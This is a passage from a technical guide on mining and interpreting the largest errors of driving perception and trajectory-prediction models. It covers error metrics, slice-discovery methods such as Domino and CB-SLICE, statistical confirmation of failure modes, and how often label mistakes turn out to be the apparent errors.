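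All these distances favour fast road users. Suppose a car travels 150 metres in eight seconds and the predicted endpoint is 5 metres off, while a pedestrian walks 6 metres and the prediction is 1.5 metres off. By FDE the car ranks higher. Relative to the distance travelled, the car's error is 3.3 percent and the pedestrian's is 25 percent, so the order reverses. The relative measure has some sense behind it, because the car covers 5 metres in about a quarter of a second, whereas the pedestrian needs two seconds to walk 1.5 metres and may by then have stepped off the kerb. (Whether either error would change what the self-driving car does is a separate matter.)

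However, relative error exaggerates small mistakes for road users that hardly move. If a parked car appears to shift by 0.1 metres because of tracking noise and the prediction is 0.2 metres off, the relative error is 200 percent. A tester can prevent this by never dividing by less than a set distance, say 5 metres, or by ranking slow and fast road users separately.

For the Waymo data, Ettinger and colleagues replace the 2-metre circle with two limits, one along the direction of travel and one sideways, and count a miss when the error exceeds either. For an eight-second prediction, the limits are 6 metres along and 3 metres sideways at speeds of 11 metres per second or more. They shrink as speed falls, reaching half those values at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction for the car in the example is a miss under the 2-metre rule but not under Waymo's, provided that the 5-metre error lies along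 the car's direction of travel.

The choice of measure can also change which type of road user looks hardest to predict. The strongest baseline that Ettinger and colleagues tested had a higher minADE for vehicles than for cyclists (1.34 against 1.26 metres) but a lower miss rate (25 against 29 percent). Waymo's motion prediction challenge computes every measure separately for each type of road user, and a tester can rank each type's errors separately too.

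A prediction model's errors also depend on how it selects the paths it outputs. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026), in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, trained one network to estimate a probability distribution over future positions, then picked six paths from it in two ways. When they picked paths to minimise the expected distance, minFDE was 1.03 metres and the miss rate was 12.0 percent. When they picked paths to cover as many different outcomes as possible, minFDE rose to 1.33 metres but the miss rate fell to 9.0 percent. Clustering paths around the most likely outcome helps one of them land very close to the truth, while spreading them out makes a miss less likely. A set of mined errors can therefore reflect the selection rule as well as the network, so testers should record both.

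### Where to cut the list

A tester can keep a fixed number of entries, a percentage, or everything above a threshold. A fixed number keeps the inspection manageable. Schubert and colleagues, for example, reviewed 200 of about 265,000 candidates on VOC by hand. With a percentage, the number of entries grows with the dataset and can become too large to view one by one, as it did for Xia and colleagues.

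Listing every error above a fixed threshold shows whether a model has improved, because the list gets shorter as the model gets better. Listing a fixed number or percentage of the worst cases does not, since the worst 5 percent is the same number of cases for a good model and a bad one. However, a threshold can produce far too long a list. One baseline that Wilson and colleagues tested missed by more than 2 metres on 42 percent of vehicle tracks, even though it could predict six paths for each.

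The number of top-ranked errors examined can also affect the conclusions. Bolya and colleagues criticise an earlier method of analysing detectors, which counted the types of error among the N most confident false alarms, because its users had to repeat the analysis for many values of N to understand the errors fully. A tester who finds that half of the top 100 errors involve cyclists should check whether this still holds for the top 200 and 400.

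Rare classes may never reach the top of a list that covers all classes. *Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) instead selects the highest-scoring images for each class. Applied to errors, the same rule would include wheelchair errors in a list that car errors would otherwise fill.

### Near-duplicates

Argoverse 2 is labeled ten times a second, so a detector that misses one pedestrian for three seconds produces 30 nearly identical entries. Seven such events would fill a list of 200. Schubert and colleagues found the same problem in KITTI, an older driving dataset, where a single wrong label, such as one on a car that had disappeared behind a bus, could appear in several consecutive frames.

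Motion datasets can have the same problem. Ettinger and colleagues cut their scenarios from 20-second clips, and the windows for their interactive validation set start 4, 5 and 6 seconds into each clip. If a car brakes unexpectedly at second 12, all three windows include the braking in the part to predict, so it can take three places in the list. Wilson and colleagues cut Argoverse 2's motion scenarios so that they don't overlap.

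The remedy is to group entries by track and keep only the worst frame from each. False alarms have no track in the labels, but a program can link them if their boxes overlap from one frame to the next. The tester should also record how many frames each group contains, since missing a pedestrian for three seconds is a different failure from missing one for a tenth of a second.

Grouping by scene removes more repetition, such as five parked cars that the detector misses for the same reason, but it can also discard unrelated failures in the same scene. Allowing up to two or three entries per scene is a reasonable compromise. Grouping should come before the cut-off, because a tester who takes the top 200 frames and then groups them may be left with only seven events.

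### The procedure

For a detector, the whole procedure looks like this, with k as the length of each list and m as the most entries allowed from one scene:

```
for each scene in the held-out data:
    run the model and match its detections to the labels
    for each labelled object, and each false alarm not paired with one:
        record the error, error type, class, track and scene

for each track and error type:
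    keep the record with the largest error
    store the number of frames it stands for

for each class and error type:
    sort the records by error, largest first
    go down the list, skipping scenes that already have m records
    stop after k records
```

A prediction model needs no matching step, and its errors can be grouped by speed instead of by error type. For either kind of model, the frame with the largest error may be the one where the object was farthest away or most hidden, so an engineer needs to watch the seconds around it before deciding what went wrong.

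## How does a list of large errors become a description of failure modes?

Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in a snowy photograph, and the miss ranks near the top of the error list. An engineer may suspect the snow, but the sign is also small, tilted and half hidden by a branch, and the detector may find most other signs in snow. The engineer can't tell from one photograph which of these conditions caused the miss. Before calling snow a failure mode, the engineer needs a coherent group of inputs, a description that someone else can use to find new members of the group, and an error rate measured on those new members.

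The error rate has to include the cases that the model gets right. If 30 percent of the mined misses are in snow, but so are 30 percent of all stop signs in the data, the misses don't show that the model does worse in snow. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, use a similar example to show the consequences of a wrong description. A company might send cars to collect data in snowy regions, or delay a launch there, even though its model handles snow as well as other conditions.

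### Slices with degraded performance

Researchers call a coherent subset of the data a slice, and the search for slices on which a model does badly slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal definition. A model h has degraded performance on a slice S if

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε.

X is an input, Y its label and h(X) the model's output. S is 1 for inputs in the slice and 0 for all others. E is the average, and ℓ is a score such as accuracy, for which higher is better. The tester chooses ε, the smallest gap worth reporting. If ε is 10 percentage points and a classifier is right on 90 percent of daytime photographs, its performance is degraded at night if it is right on 75 percent of night photographs, but not if it is right on 82 percent.

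Some teams compare the slice with the whole dataset instead of with the inputs outside it, which makes the gap look smaller. If a slice makes up a fifth of the data, and a model is right on 60 percent of the slice and 80 percent of the rest, its overall accuracy is 76 percent. The gap is then 16 points instead of 20.

The averages in the definition cover all inputs of that kind, including ones nobody has recorded yet, so a tester can only estimate them. The definition allows any subset, even "the 50 images with the largest errors", so Eyuboglu and colleagues also require a slice to match a concept that an expert would recognise.

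For models that predict paths, the description should use only information available to the model when it made the prediction. "Pedestrians standing at a kerb" is acceptable, but "pedestrians who turn back within the next six seconds" relies on what happened afterwards.

### Domino

Domino is a program that searches labelled images for slices without any list of what to look for. It works in three steps:

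1. It converts each image to an embedding using CLIP, a pair of networks that other researchers trained on captioned images. CLIP gives an image and a phrase that describes it similar embeddings.
2. It sorts the images into groups that look alike and on which the tested model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. It finds the phrase that best describes each group.

The second step fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of labels, and a typical mix of predictions. With z for an image's embedding, y for its label and ŷ for the tested model's prediction, the fitting program looks for groups that make this quantity large across all the images:

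Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ.

Here P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms are the probabilities of that embedding, label and prediction within the group. The number γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance. At γ = 0 the program groups the images by appearance alone. At a high γ it tends to form groups such as "cyclists that the model called pedestrians", even if the photographs in them have little else in common.

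To describe a group of images, Domino averages their embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of several thousand phrases and returns the closest. Without the subtraction, the closest phrase for a group of cyclists at night might be just "cyclist".

Testing a program like this requires knowing the right answer, so Eyuboglu and colleagues planted weaknesses in 1,235 test cases made from everyday photographs, faces, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made a subclass rare in the training data, made the correct class coincide with something irrelevant, or gave one subclass many wrong labels, which can form a cluster that looks like a failure mode. Some of the tested models were real classifiers. The team simulated the others so that it could scatter all the remaining errors at random.

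Domino found the planted slice in 36 percent of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs and faces, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the type of weakness, and the name was among its top ten phrases in 49 to 57 percent. Because Domino missed most of the planted slices, an engineer who gets no useful groups from it can't conclude that the model has no weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues caution that such tools could give a false sense of security.

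The results also varied by type of weakness. The team measured precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. On rare and mislabelled slices in everyday images, Domino's mixture model scored 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method given the same embeddings. But when the weakness came from a spurious correlation, a baseline that sorted images by label and prediction did better.

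### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Planted slices test whether a program can recover a known group. In practice, a person looks at the group and decides what is wrong with the model. Johnson and colleagues tested how often people get this right.

They trained a classifier to recognise objects in COCO photographs and looked at aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and a similar program called PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups of images on which the classifier did badly. As a baseline, they made another 20 groups by picking misclassified images at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced them, and wrote a hypothesis about each, such as "broccoli on pizza".

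To check a hypothesis, the team used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted the description, confirmed the matches by eye, and measured the classifier's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They called a hypothesis correct if this accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than the classifier's accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had at least 15 matching photographs, the minimum required.

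| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Looking at random errors resembles an engineer scrolling through a model's mistakes, and in this study it led to a wrong conclusion about two times in three. With Domino, more than a quarter were still wrong. The participants were students looking at everyday objects, so the rates may differ for engineers who know their own data. The team also drew the matching photographs from the pool that the programs had searched, which is a weaker check than collecting new ones.

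Participants also could not tell from the images which of their hypotheses were correct. For each group, they recorded how many of the 20 images matched their description. Among hypotheses that matched at least 15 images, 60 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses from the two programs. Earlier researchers had often judged slice discovery by whether people could describe the groups, but this result suggests that being able to describe a group is little evidence that the description is correct.

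Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of all bicycles, and also 10 percent of the 300 bicycles that are leaning against a wall. A program that groups similar-looking errors may put those 30 misses together. An engineer looks at 20 of them and concludes that walls are the problem. The description fits every image, but the detector found the other 270 bicycles against walls, and its miss rate there is the same as for bicycles overall. Because the program selected inputs for their large errors, the error rate in the group it returns will usually be higher than on new inputs of the same kind.

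Participants also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25 percent of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30 percent, each gave a different explanation.

### From whole images to single objects

Domino was built for classifiers, and an embedding of a whole street scene contains little information about the one pedestrian that a detector missed. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore embeds each false alarm and each missed object separately, together with a surrounding region twice its size. It looks for dense clusters of these errors and leaves out isolated ones. Language models then explain each error and summarize each cluster.

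Six engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX on detectors trained with PASCAL photographs. For a car detector, it returned 13 clusters, including one of airport scenes and one in which the detector mistook motorcycles for cars. The engineers could also form clusters themselves. In the results for a person detector, one engineer noticed a dense patch of people with horses that the program had not marked as a cluster. Some of the written explanations were wrong. According to one cluster's summary, the dog detector mistook towels and pillows for dogs, but the errors more likely occurred because these objects partly hid the dogs.

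One of the engineers wondered whether snow affected the car detector and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The resulting slice held 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars, with a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The engineer concluded that snow-covered cars and low visibility could impair the detector. But the search ran over written explanations, which VISLIX generates only for errors. VISLIX then adds correct detections that are close enough to the errors in the embedding space. A car that the detector found easily in light snow might not be counted, so the recall of 0.27 doesn't measure how often the detector finds cars in snow. Measuring that would require looking at all the snowy photographs.

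### Proposing the failure before looking for it

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order. Instead of grouping errors and then describing the groups, their program writes descriptions and then tests each one on detections and misses. A language model proposes conditions that might make the task hard, such as "bicycle at night". It proposes more after reading captions of sample regions from the dataset. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then looks at each region and judges whether the description fits. If a and b are its raw scores for answering "yes" and "no", the match score is

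c = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

For example, when a exceeds b by 2, c is 0.88. The regions include objects that the detector found, so the program can check whether errors become more common as the description fits better. It takes the regions with a match score above 0.5, sorts them by score, and slides a window along the list. In each window, it fits a straight line of error against match score, and it keeps the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2.

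In the team's examples, "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" passed this test. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and "cars occluded severely by trees" had too few examples to judge.

Taking the steepest window makes it easier for a hypothesis to pass by chance, especially when the windows are small. If a window holds five regions with match scores from 0.90 to 0.94, and the detector happens to be wrong on the top three, the slope is 30, far above the limit. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which makes such chance passes less likely. It agreed with the known failure modes about equally well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.78 against 0.77), so it seems the safer choice.

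To evaluate the method, the team built a benchmark from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, traffic and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 failure modes, half for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking which errors belonged to each failure mode. On detection, GH-ESD reached a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which gives each object tags such as "occluded" and searches for combinations with many errors. HiBug2 also returned 3,666 slices for people to read, against 102 for GH-ESD. Relations, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, are hard to express as tags.

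Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 74 percent of the 102 slices as related to a known failure mode, and together the slices covered 90 percent of the known modes. However, the same model had also generated the hypotheses. The benchmark is also cleaner than real data, because the team replaced the models' outputs with the correct answers wherever an error belonged to none of the defined failure modes, while an engineer's own list will contain many such errors.

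### Using the model's own concepts

Domino, VISLIX and GH-ESD all use a separate model to describe failures, so a description may reflect what that model detects rather than the cause of the tested model's errors. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first estimate whether each concept on a list, such as "medium size" or "lake background", is present, and then choose the class from those estimates alone. Any mistake must therefore come from a wrong estimate or from how the model combines the estimates.

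CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified images and finds the concepts that most affect the model's answers. For a concept that the model considers present with probability c, it computes

T = (1 − c) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + c · D(y₁ ‖ y),

where y is the model's original set of class probabilities, y₀ and y₁ are what they become when the concept is set to absent or present, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the concepts with the highest average T for each class and clusters the misclassified images by the model's estimates of those concepts. It explains each cluster by the concepts that most determine which images fall into it.

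On four datasets with two known weaknesses each, it usually recovered them better than the alternatives. The table gives the precision-at-10 for concept models whose two parts were trained together:

| Dataset | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds and backgrounds) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
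| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. In the Waterbirds training photographs, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier may rely on the background. Domino scored between 0.53 and 0.72 on Waterbirds in this comparison, but 1.00 in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The two teams tested different classifiers, and a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

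CB-SLICE's explanations can correct a plausible guess about why a model fails. In one Waterbirds cluster, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds. CB-SLICE attributed the errors to "medium size", which the model had wrongly marked as present. About 94 percent of the birds with that label in the dataset are waterbirds. The watery background was the more obvious explanation, but the model classified about 80 percent of landbirds on water correctly. On pairs of handwritten digits, CB-SLICE also found that the model often read a 3 on the right as a 2, an error nobody had deliberately introduced.

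The method needs a concept bottleneck model and concept labels that cover whatever goes wrong, so it can't directly diagnose an ordinary detector already running in a car. It clusters only mistakes, so it doesn't show how often the model fails on a given kind of image. It ranks the clusters to read first by how similar their members are and how consistently the model gives them the same wrong class, with a penalty for very small clusters. Similarity and consistency are measures of coherence, which did not predict correct hypotheses in the study by Johnson and colleagues.

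### Editing simulated scenes

A simulator allows a more direct test, because an engineer can change one thing in a scene and see whether the detector gets worse. Resnick, Litany and colleagues did this in CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Causal Scene BERT* (2022). They wrote each scene as a sequence of symbols for the weather, the camera, and the type, position and rotation of every vehicle. They then trained a masked language model, a network that fills in missing symbols, on many of these sequences. To edit a scene, they hid one element, had the network generate a plausible replacement, and rendered the edited scene.

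They edited 10,000 scenes and recorded how often each kind of change lowered the detector's score by at least 0.2. Across all edits, this happened 10.2 percent of the time. The rate was 24.4 percent in 123 cases involving one type of bicycle, the Diamondback, 19.4 percent in 36 cases of dark, cloudy weather, and 15 percent in 20 cases where a car was turned to face the camera.

The team then built new test sets in which each suspected group was common. The detector did very badly on bicycles, with an AP below 0.30, and poorly on the rotated cars. But it did well in dark, cloudy weather, which surprised them.

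The small counts may explain part of the surprise. In the weather group, 7 of 36 edits were bad, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 35 percent for the true rate. That range includes the 10.2 percent rate for edits in general. The interval for the Diamondback is about 18 to 33 percent, clearly above the general rate. The facing cars had only 3 bad edits and an interval of roughly 5 to 36 percent, yet they turned out to be hard. So the first search produced a reasonable list of possible failure modes, and the new test sets were needed to tell which were real.

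The team also used the groups to identify possible causes. Bicycles were rare in the training data, and the simulated traffic seldom produced cars facing the camera. Adding training scenes from the named groups raised the AP on bicycles above 0.50. Adding scenes chosen by plain error mining, which ignores what the scenes have in common, raised it to 0.43 but did slightly better on rotated cars.

The method requires full control of the scene, so Resnick and colleagues could not apply it to real recordings. Changing just two elements in a row produced scenes unlike the originals.

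### Failures that the data don't contain

Neither mining errors nor grouping them can reveal a failure that nobody has recorded. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) try to get round this in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* by testing an image classifier with text. Their classifier takes CLIP embeddings as input. CLIP gives a photograph and its description related embeddings, so they can give the classifier the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" and see which class it predicts.

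This worked well on Waterbirds. The accuracy predicted from the text was 33 percent for waterbirds on land, and the classifier's accuracy on real photographs was 32 percent. Results were less reliable for a classifier that the team had trained on only orange triangles and green squares. The text correctly showed that it failed on green triangles, but the predicted accuracy on pink triangles was 50 percent, when the actual accuracy was almost 99 percent.

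The approach can therefore suggest which situations to record, but the recordings are still needed. It works only for classifiers built on embeddings shared by images and text, and it works poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as texture or an object's orientation.

### Testing many slices on the same errors

The more slices a program examines, the more of them will look bad by luck. Suppose none of HiBug2's 3,666 slices were a real weakness. If a tester checked each at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 183 would still be flagged as weaknesses. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which presents the tool Slice Finder, says the problem is worse in small samples, where most slices contain few examples.

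Statisticians have standard corrections for testing many slices at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of slices tested, a strict rule that can hide real weaknesses. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the slices it flags.

Corrections work better when fewer slices are tested. *SubROC* (2025) splits the data in two, searches one part for slices, and tests only those slices on the other part. For each slice, it draws 1,000 random subsets of the second part with the same size and mix of classes as the slice, and checks how often a subset's score is as extreme as the slice's. It then corrects for the number of slices tested.

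Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each part. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026), which deals with the same problem in studies of treatment effects, notes that splitting gives valid results without extra assumptions but may miss real differences. This is a serious drawback for driving data, because the slices that matter most are often rare. If a dataset has 24 people in wheelchairs, an even split leaves about 12 for the test.

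### Confirming a slice on fresh data

For an object detector, a tester can confirm a suspected failure mode as follows:

1. Before mining, set aside whole drives, not single frames, that nobody will search for errors.
2. Write down the description, including the borderline cases. For "cyclists partly hidden by parked cars", decide how much of the cyclist must be hidden.
3. Find the matching cyclists in the reserved drives without looking at the detector's output. If there are too many, take a random sample.
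4. Check the labels, for the cyclists that the detector found as well as for those it missed.
5. Compare the miss rate with that of the other cyclists, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

Suppose the reserved drives contain 120 partly hidden cyclists, of whom the detector misses 42, and 880 others, of whom it misses 88. The miss rates are 35 and 10 percent. With p₁ and n₁ for the miss rate and number of cyclists in the slice, and p₀ and n₀ for the rest, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

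(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 · √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

This gives 25 percentage points, plus or minus 9. The whole interval, from 16 to 34, lies above a minimum gap of 10 points, so the slice passes. If the team had tested ten suspected slices on the reserved drives, a Bonferroni correction would replace 1.96 with 2.81. The interval would widen to 12–38 points, and the slice would still pass.

Now suppose that the slice is people in wheelchairs, and the detector misses 4 of 12. The miss rate is 33 percent, almost the same as before, but an interval suited to small samples runs from 14 to 61 percent. If the detector misses 10 percent of other pedestrians, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 50 points. The tester should report the weakness as neither confirmed nor ruled out, and look for more recordings of people in wheelchairs.

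These intervals are valid only if each cyclist is an independent piece of evidence. If 30 of the 42 misses come from one street in one afternoon, the real uncertainty is much larger. A tester can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole drives, recalculating the difference each time, and using the spread of the results as the interval.

A confirmed slice may still have the wrong explanation. Partly hidden cyclists may also be farther away on average, and distance alone could make them harder to detect. The tester can check this by comparing partly hidden and fully visible cyclists at similar distances. If the gap in detection rates shrinks from 25 points to 5, distance explains most of the problem, and collecting more images of cyclists behind parked cars would be a poor way to fix it.

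## How many of the largest errors are mistakes in the labels?

If a detector finds a cyclist that the annotators missed, the test counts the detection as a false alarm, which looks worse the more confident the detector was. Although label errors like this are uncommon in most datasets, they often appear near the top of an error list.

### Why label errors collect at the top

Suppose that 200 of 10,000 labels, or 2 percent, are wrong. A good model disagrees with most wrong labels, so assume that 90 percent of the wrong labels and 3 percent of the correct ones get a high loss. The high-loss cases then include 180 wrong labels and 294 correct ones. Label errors make up 38 percent of these cases, 19 times their share of the whole dataset.

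In general, with e for the share of labels that are wrong, h for the share of wrong labels that get a high loss, and c for the share of correct labels that do,

share of label errors among high-loss cases = e·h / (e·h + (1 − e)·c).

A better model raises this share. If c falls from 3 to 0.5 percent, only 49 correct labels still have a high loss, and label errors make up 180 of the 229 cases, or 79 percent. The list has as many label errors as before but far fewer real failures. (FaceNet's developers gave a similar reason for not training on the hardest examples.)

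Schubert and colleagues, who rank boxes by loss in order to find label errors, proved that the loss can separate wrong class labels from correct ones. They assume that annotators pick a wrong class with the same probability p for every input, choosing at random among the other C − 1 classes. They also assume that the model has learned the resulting mix of right and wrong labels closely. It then gives the true class a probability near 1 − p and every other class a probability near p/(C − 1). For any margin κ above zero, if

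p < (1 − 2κ) · (C − 1)/C,

then correct labels have a loss below −log(1 − p − κ), and wrong labels have a loss above −log(κ + p/(C − 1)), which is higher. With ten classes, p = 0.1 and κ = 0.1, every correct label has a loss below 0.22 and every wrong one a loss above 2.20.

The result may fail on a share 2ε/κ² of the inputs, where ε measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies of the labels. In the example, ε can be at most 0.00025 if the result is to cover 95 percent of inputs. A model that accurate has almost no hard inputs left, so nearly every large loss must come from a wrong label. The proof therefore assumes that the model has almost none of the real failures a tester is looking for. It also covers only wrong classes, not missing or misplaced boxes, and real annotators don't make mistakes at random. For example, they overlook distant pedestrians more often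 than near ones.

### What reviewers found in real lists

People have to check the entries to find the actual share of label mistakes. Schubert and colleagues reviewed the 200 boxes with the highest loss in each of four public datasets, and counted a label as correct when they were unsure.

| Dataset | Boxes with a label error | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 11.5% | Label on background |
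| BDD100K (driving) | 15.5% | Wrong class |
| COCO | 24.5% | Wrong class |
| KITTI (driving) | 47.5% | Label on background |

So between about a tenth and a half of the largest errors were label errors. Near-identical frames inflate the figure for KITTI.

The share of actual label errors was much higher in the separate lists of possible unlabelled objects, at 61 percent on COCO and 71.5 percent on Pascal VOC. It reached 97 percent on a company's private photographs of cars, in which annotators had to label parts such as doors and mirrors. There, 194 of the 200 boxes that could have been mistaken for the detector's false alarms marked real labelling errors.

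Image classifiers have the same problem. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier, ViT-3B, made on 20,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Earlier reviewers had recorded several acceptable labels for many of the photographs, but 298 of the apparent mistakes (44 percent) still turned out to be acceptable answers, unclear cases or images with a bad label. In one, the model answered "bagel" for a photograph of an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

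The other 378 were real mistakes, and the reviewers judged about 40 percent of them obvious, meaning that a person who knew the classes would not make them. A second classifier, Greedy Soups, then gave 198 answers that nobody had reviewed. Of these, 82 were correct and 10 more were problematic, so the labels were still incomplete for scoring a second model after the first model's errors had been checked. The team also found 797 test images that were exact copies of training images but had different labels from the originals.

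### Re-annotating four public datasets

An error list contains only the label errors that the model disagreed with. To count the rest, someone has to label the images again. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this for COCO, Pascal VOC, KITTI and Cityscapes, another set of street scenes, using 5,000 hours of paid annotation. They split the work into small tasks:

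1. Three annotators in turn marked every object that might belong to a given class, including doubtful ones.
2. Two annotators drew or corrected a tight box around each mark.
3. Eleven annotators chose a class for each box. Their votes form a soft label, such as 80 percent "car" and 20 percent "van".
4. The team collected more votes on ambiguous boxes, and experts removed duplicates.

For COCO, the new labels cover only the validation images. For the Cityscapes training images, they consist of the original boxes plus added boxes for objects that had been missed. In a sample of 600 KITTI images, experts judged that the new labels still missed 11.6 percent of the visible objects, compared with 41.5 percent for the original labels.

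The table compares the original labels with the new ones. A new box counts as missing from the original labels if it hardly overlaps any original box, and as misplaced if the overlap (IoU) is between 0.1 and 0.5. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a soft label that gives one class at least 80 percent.

| Dataset | Increase in objects | Missing boxes | Misplaced boxes | Missing, large and clear | Misplaced, large and clear |
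|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5.1% | 5,249 | 2,385 | 2,229 | 1,318 |
| Pascal VOC | 8.6% | 3,654 | 2,210 | 761 | 1,290 |
| COCO | 40.0% | 16,219 | 7,736 | 2,685 | 3,497 |
| KITTI | 60.0% | 22,710 | 7,167 | 961 | 2,174 |

Wrong classes were rare, at 2.6 percent of the original labels on KITTI and under 1 percent on the other datasets. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that missing boxes are the main kind of label error, which is true across all objects. Among large and clear objects, however, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four datasets. The two categories are not fully separate, because an unlabelled object that partly overlaps a labelled neighbour can count as misplaced.

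Not all of the differences are mistakes. COCO's original annotators could draw one box around a crowd or a pile, while the new labels give each visible item its own box. This helps explain why the number of labeled carrots rose more than fivefold.

### Where KITTI's extra objects come from

KITTI's makers marked parts of many images as "don't care" regions and left the objects in them unlabelled. The new labels include those objects, which accounts for most of the missing boxes:

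| Missing boxes counted | Training part | Validation part |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17,371 | 5,339 |
| Outside "don't care" regions | 4,933 | 1,717 |
| Outside those regions and at least 40 pixels tall | 425 | 120 |

About 71 percent of the 22,710 missing boxes lie in regions that the original annotators deliberately ignored, and most of the rest are small. Only 545 are large objects in parts of the image that the annotators were supposed to cover, or about 1.4 for every 100 original labels. The 60 percent increase is therefore a poor measure of how often KITTI's annotators overlooked a large, nearby car. However, 1.4 percent is close to the 2 percent in the opening example, so these errors could still make up much of a good detector's error list.

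The ignored regions also affect what detectors learn. Most detectors kept roughly the same order under the new labels, but on KITTI the order changed. RT-DETR-L, which the team had trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from an AP of 0.785 to 0.273. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description and had no such training, rose from 0.292 to 0.394 and moved from fourth place to first. This is probably because detectors trained on KITTI had learned to leave out the objects that its annotators left out. When the training and test labels have the same gap, leaving out those objects doesn't count as an error, so the gap doesn't appear in the error list.

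### Why two studies disagree about loss ranking

Penquitt and colleagues used their new labels to test methods for finding label errors. The loss ranking of Schubert and colleagues had F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.26 on the four datasets, worse than simply sorting a detector's false alarms by confidence, which scored between 0.34 and 0.59.

One reason is that the studies measured different things. Schubert and colleagues counted the label errors among 200 entries, while an F1 score also depends on how many label errors the method misses, so a mostly correct list can still score low. Their best list for COCO's validation images contained 125 unlabelled objects, less than 1 percent of the 16,219 that the other team counted in those images.

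The mix of errors also differed between the simulated and real labels. Schubert and colleagues first simulated four kinds of error in equal numbers: deleted labels, changed classes, shifted boxes and labels placed on background. The loss was the only score they tried that could find all four. Confidence is nearly useless for shifted boxes and does badly on labels placed on background, but for deleted labels on driving images it beat the loss with one of the two networks they tried (an F1 of 0.48 against 0.42). Most real label errors are missing boxes, which suits the confidence ranking. Real missing boxes are also harder to find than simulated ones, because annotators tend to overlook small and hidden objects, while the simulation deleted labels at random.

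Finally, the comparison used Grounding DINO for the confidence ranking but Cascade R-CNN for the loss ranking, because the loss method needs a two-stage detector. When both rankings used Cascade R-CNN, the confidence ranking's score on KITTI fell from 0.59 to 0.29, against 0.23 for the loss ranking, and the gap on Pascal VOC disappeared. This Cascade R-CNN was also weak. Its AP on Pascal VOC was 0.41 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, whereas Schubert and colleagues' detector had reached 0.83 on an older edition. A weak detector has a high loss on many correctly labelled objects, which makes label errors hard to find among its real failures.

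The two studies suggest ranking false alarms by confidence to find missing labels, and ranking labelled objects by loss to find wrong classes and labels placed on background. Neither ranking finds every error. MetaDetect, which trains a second model to judge whether each detection is right, did better than both on large and clear KITTI errors, with an F1 of 0.41.

### Labels bought for driving data

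Carmakers and suppliers often pay outside companies to label their recordings. In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) checked such labels on lidar recordings, in which a laser scanner measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. They found errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset. They also searched one 15-second scene of their own data exhaustively and found 24 road users that the labelling company had missed.

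Their program, Fixy, uses the fact that a real object behaves consistently over time. It runs a detector on each frame, links overlapping detections into tracks, and keeps the tracks that have no human label. It then scores how plausible each track is, using the box volumes and speeds of objects that people have already labelled. This is a learned observation assertion: a statement about what real objects look like, with limits that come from data instead of from an engineer. The score of a track is

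(1/n) · Σᵢ ln fᵢ,

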